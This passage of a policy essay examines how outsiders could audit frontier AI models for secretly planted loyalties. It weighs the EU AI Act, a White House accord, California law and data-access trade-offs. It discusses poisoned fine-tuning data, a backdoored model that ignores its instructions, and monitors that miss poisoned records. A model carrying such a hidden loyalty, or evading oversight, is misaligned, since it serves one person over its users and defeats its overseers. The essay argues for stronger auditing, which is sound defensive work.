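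All of this is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord morally binding, praised the companies' self-policing and told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex. That difficulty is real, but it is a weak reason to leave the job to insiders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law.

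Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. A second professional auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Without a common standard, a company with something to hide can hire the cheapest and least thorough firm.

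Even a common standard may not help outsiders if they can't read it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August about the regulation of frontier models. A customer would learn very little about secret loyalties from hearing that a model had passed an audit against unpublished rules.

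### Laws in Europe and the United States

European regulators have stronger powers than the accord gives anyone. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them against cyberattack. On request, they must also give the AI Office documentation on the training data, including its origin and how they selected and filtered it. This documentation contains more than the public summary, but it only describes the data. If it isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

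These experts could in principle ask for fine-tuning data as well, but the article doesn't explicitly list training data, and it provides for investigations rather than routine audits. Someone would first need a reason to suspect the model, which a well-hidden loyalty wouldn't provide. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further on outside testing, calling for developers to bring in independent evaluators except when a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

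Article 15 of the Act names data poisoning and requires protection against it in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. That duty falls on the company selling the system, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model has no practical way to search the original training data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to addressing tampering by insiders. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. The word "unauthorised" weakens this requirement, since a chief executive who orders a change can claim to have authorised it. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. Most other state efforts concern narrower subjects, such as chatbots and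 automated decisions, according to Duball.

OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate" for government purchases. In comments for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an analyst objects that the framework's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, though they are presented as a list. The objection applies well to secret loyalties, because an audit of fine-tuning data is of little use until someone has secured the records and given the auditor a right to see them.

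The US government's rules for its own staff and contractors could matter more than any of these, because the government can refuse to use a model it doesn't trust. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most official definitions of insider risk refer to a person or personnel. A contractor's employee who poisoned a model would be covered by these definitions, but the poisoned model might not be, even if it had access to classified networks. Over 1.3 million people already use GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform.

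Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the settings where they will be used, monitor them continuously and define what behaviour would cause a model to lose its access. They are concerned with models that develop unwanted aims by accident, but their proposal applies at least as well to planted loyalties. A single inspection at the time of purchase would miss a loyalty that the supplier added in a later update.

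### What developers' own documents cover

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If the training works, a model that builds its successors should refuse to make them loyal to one person, which would make it harder for a chief executive to implant such a loyalty. But this instruction gives auditors no access to anything, and a model that already has a secret loyalty would presumably ignore it.

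The company's August risk report rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. Because the report names a category that includes planted loyalties, an outside reviewer can ask for the evidence. But the company assigned the rating itself, and its staff and leaders are among the possible culprits, so the rating would reassure outsiders more if someone independent had checked the fine-tuning records behind it.

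### Should auditors see everything?

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping their data private, most obviously to protect trade secrets. A fine-tuning set shows what a developer wants its model to do and how the developer trains it, so a competitor could learn a lot by reading it. Sharing the data only with an auditor still carries some risk, because an auditing firm may have several AI companies as clients.

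A company could give an outside evaluator full access but still redact the report before release, on the grounds that rivals could learn from it. That reason may be good, but readers would have to accept the evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence. In an audit for secret loyalties, the most informative evidence might be 250 conversations that favour the chief executive, and the chief executive shouldn't decide whether to redact them.

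Forethought proposes giving sensitive information to several trusted parties instead of publishing it, and having independent auditors judge whether the redactions are appropriate. The auditors could also read the data in the kind of secure data centre proposed for re-running training. This addresses most of the trade-secret objection. It doesn't help a company that distrusts every available auditor, though such a company still expects its customers to trust it.

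Protecting privacy is harder because fine-tuning data can include users' chats, some of them medical or legal, and the users never agreed to let an auditor read them. A dataset monitor could scan all the data where it is stored and show people only the records it flags, but by a rough estimate, Lamerton and Roger's monitor missed more than half of the poisoned records. Removing names first would protect users but could also hide the loyalty, because the principal's name is often the best clue. A better compromise is to replace each private person's name with a unique code used throughout the dataset and leave public figures' names unchanged. An auditor who found one code in 250 flattering conversations could then ask a court or regulator to reveal the person's name. Some users would still be identifiable from the details of their chats.

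The last objection is that disclosure teaches attackers how auditors work. This justifies keeping test scenarios secret, but it is a weak argument against giving auditors the data, since an auditor can read a company's training examples without revealing how it will search them. If anything, the objection counts against audits that the company designs for itself. When the chief executive is a suspect, the auditor has to keep the tests secret from the company too, so it can't use the company's own test suite.

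When audit tests are secret, outsiders can't tell a thorough auditor from a lazy one. A third party could help by using the planted-loyalty exercise to give each auditing firm a few models, some of them secretly loyal, and publishing how many loyal models each firm caught and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged, without revealing the firms' methods.
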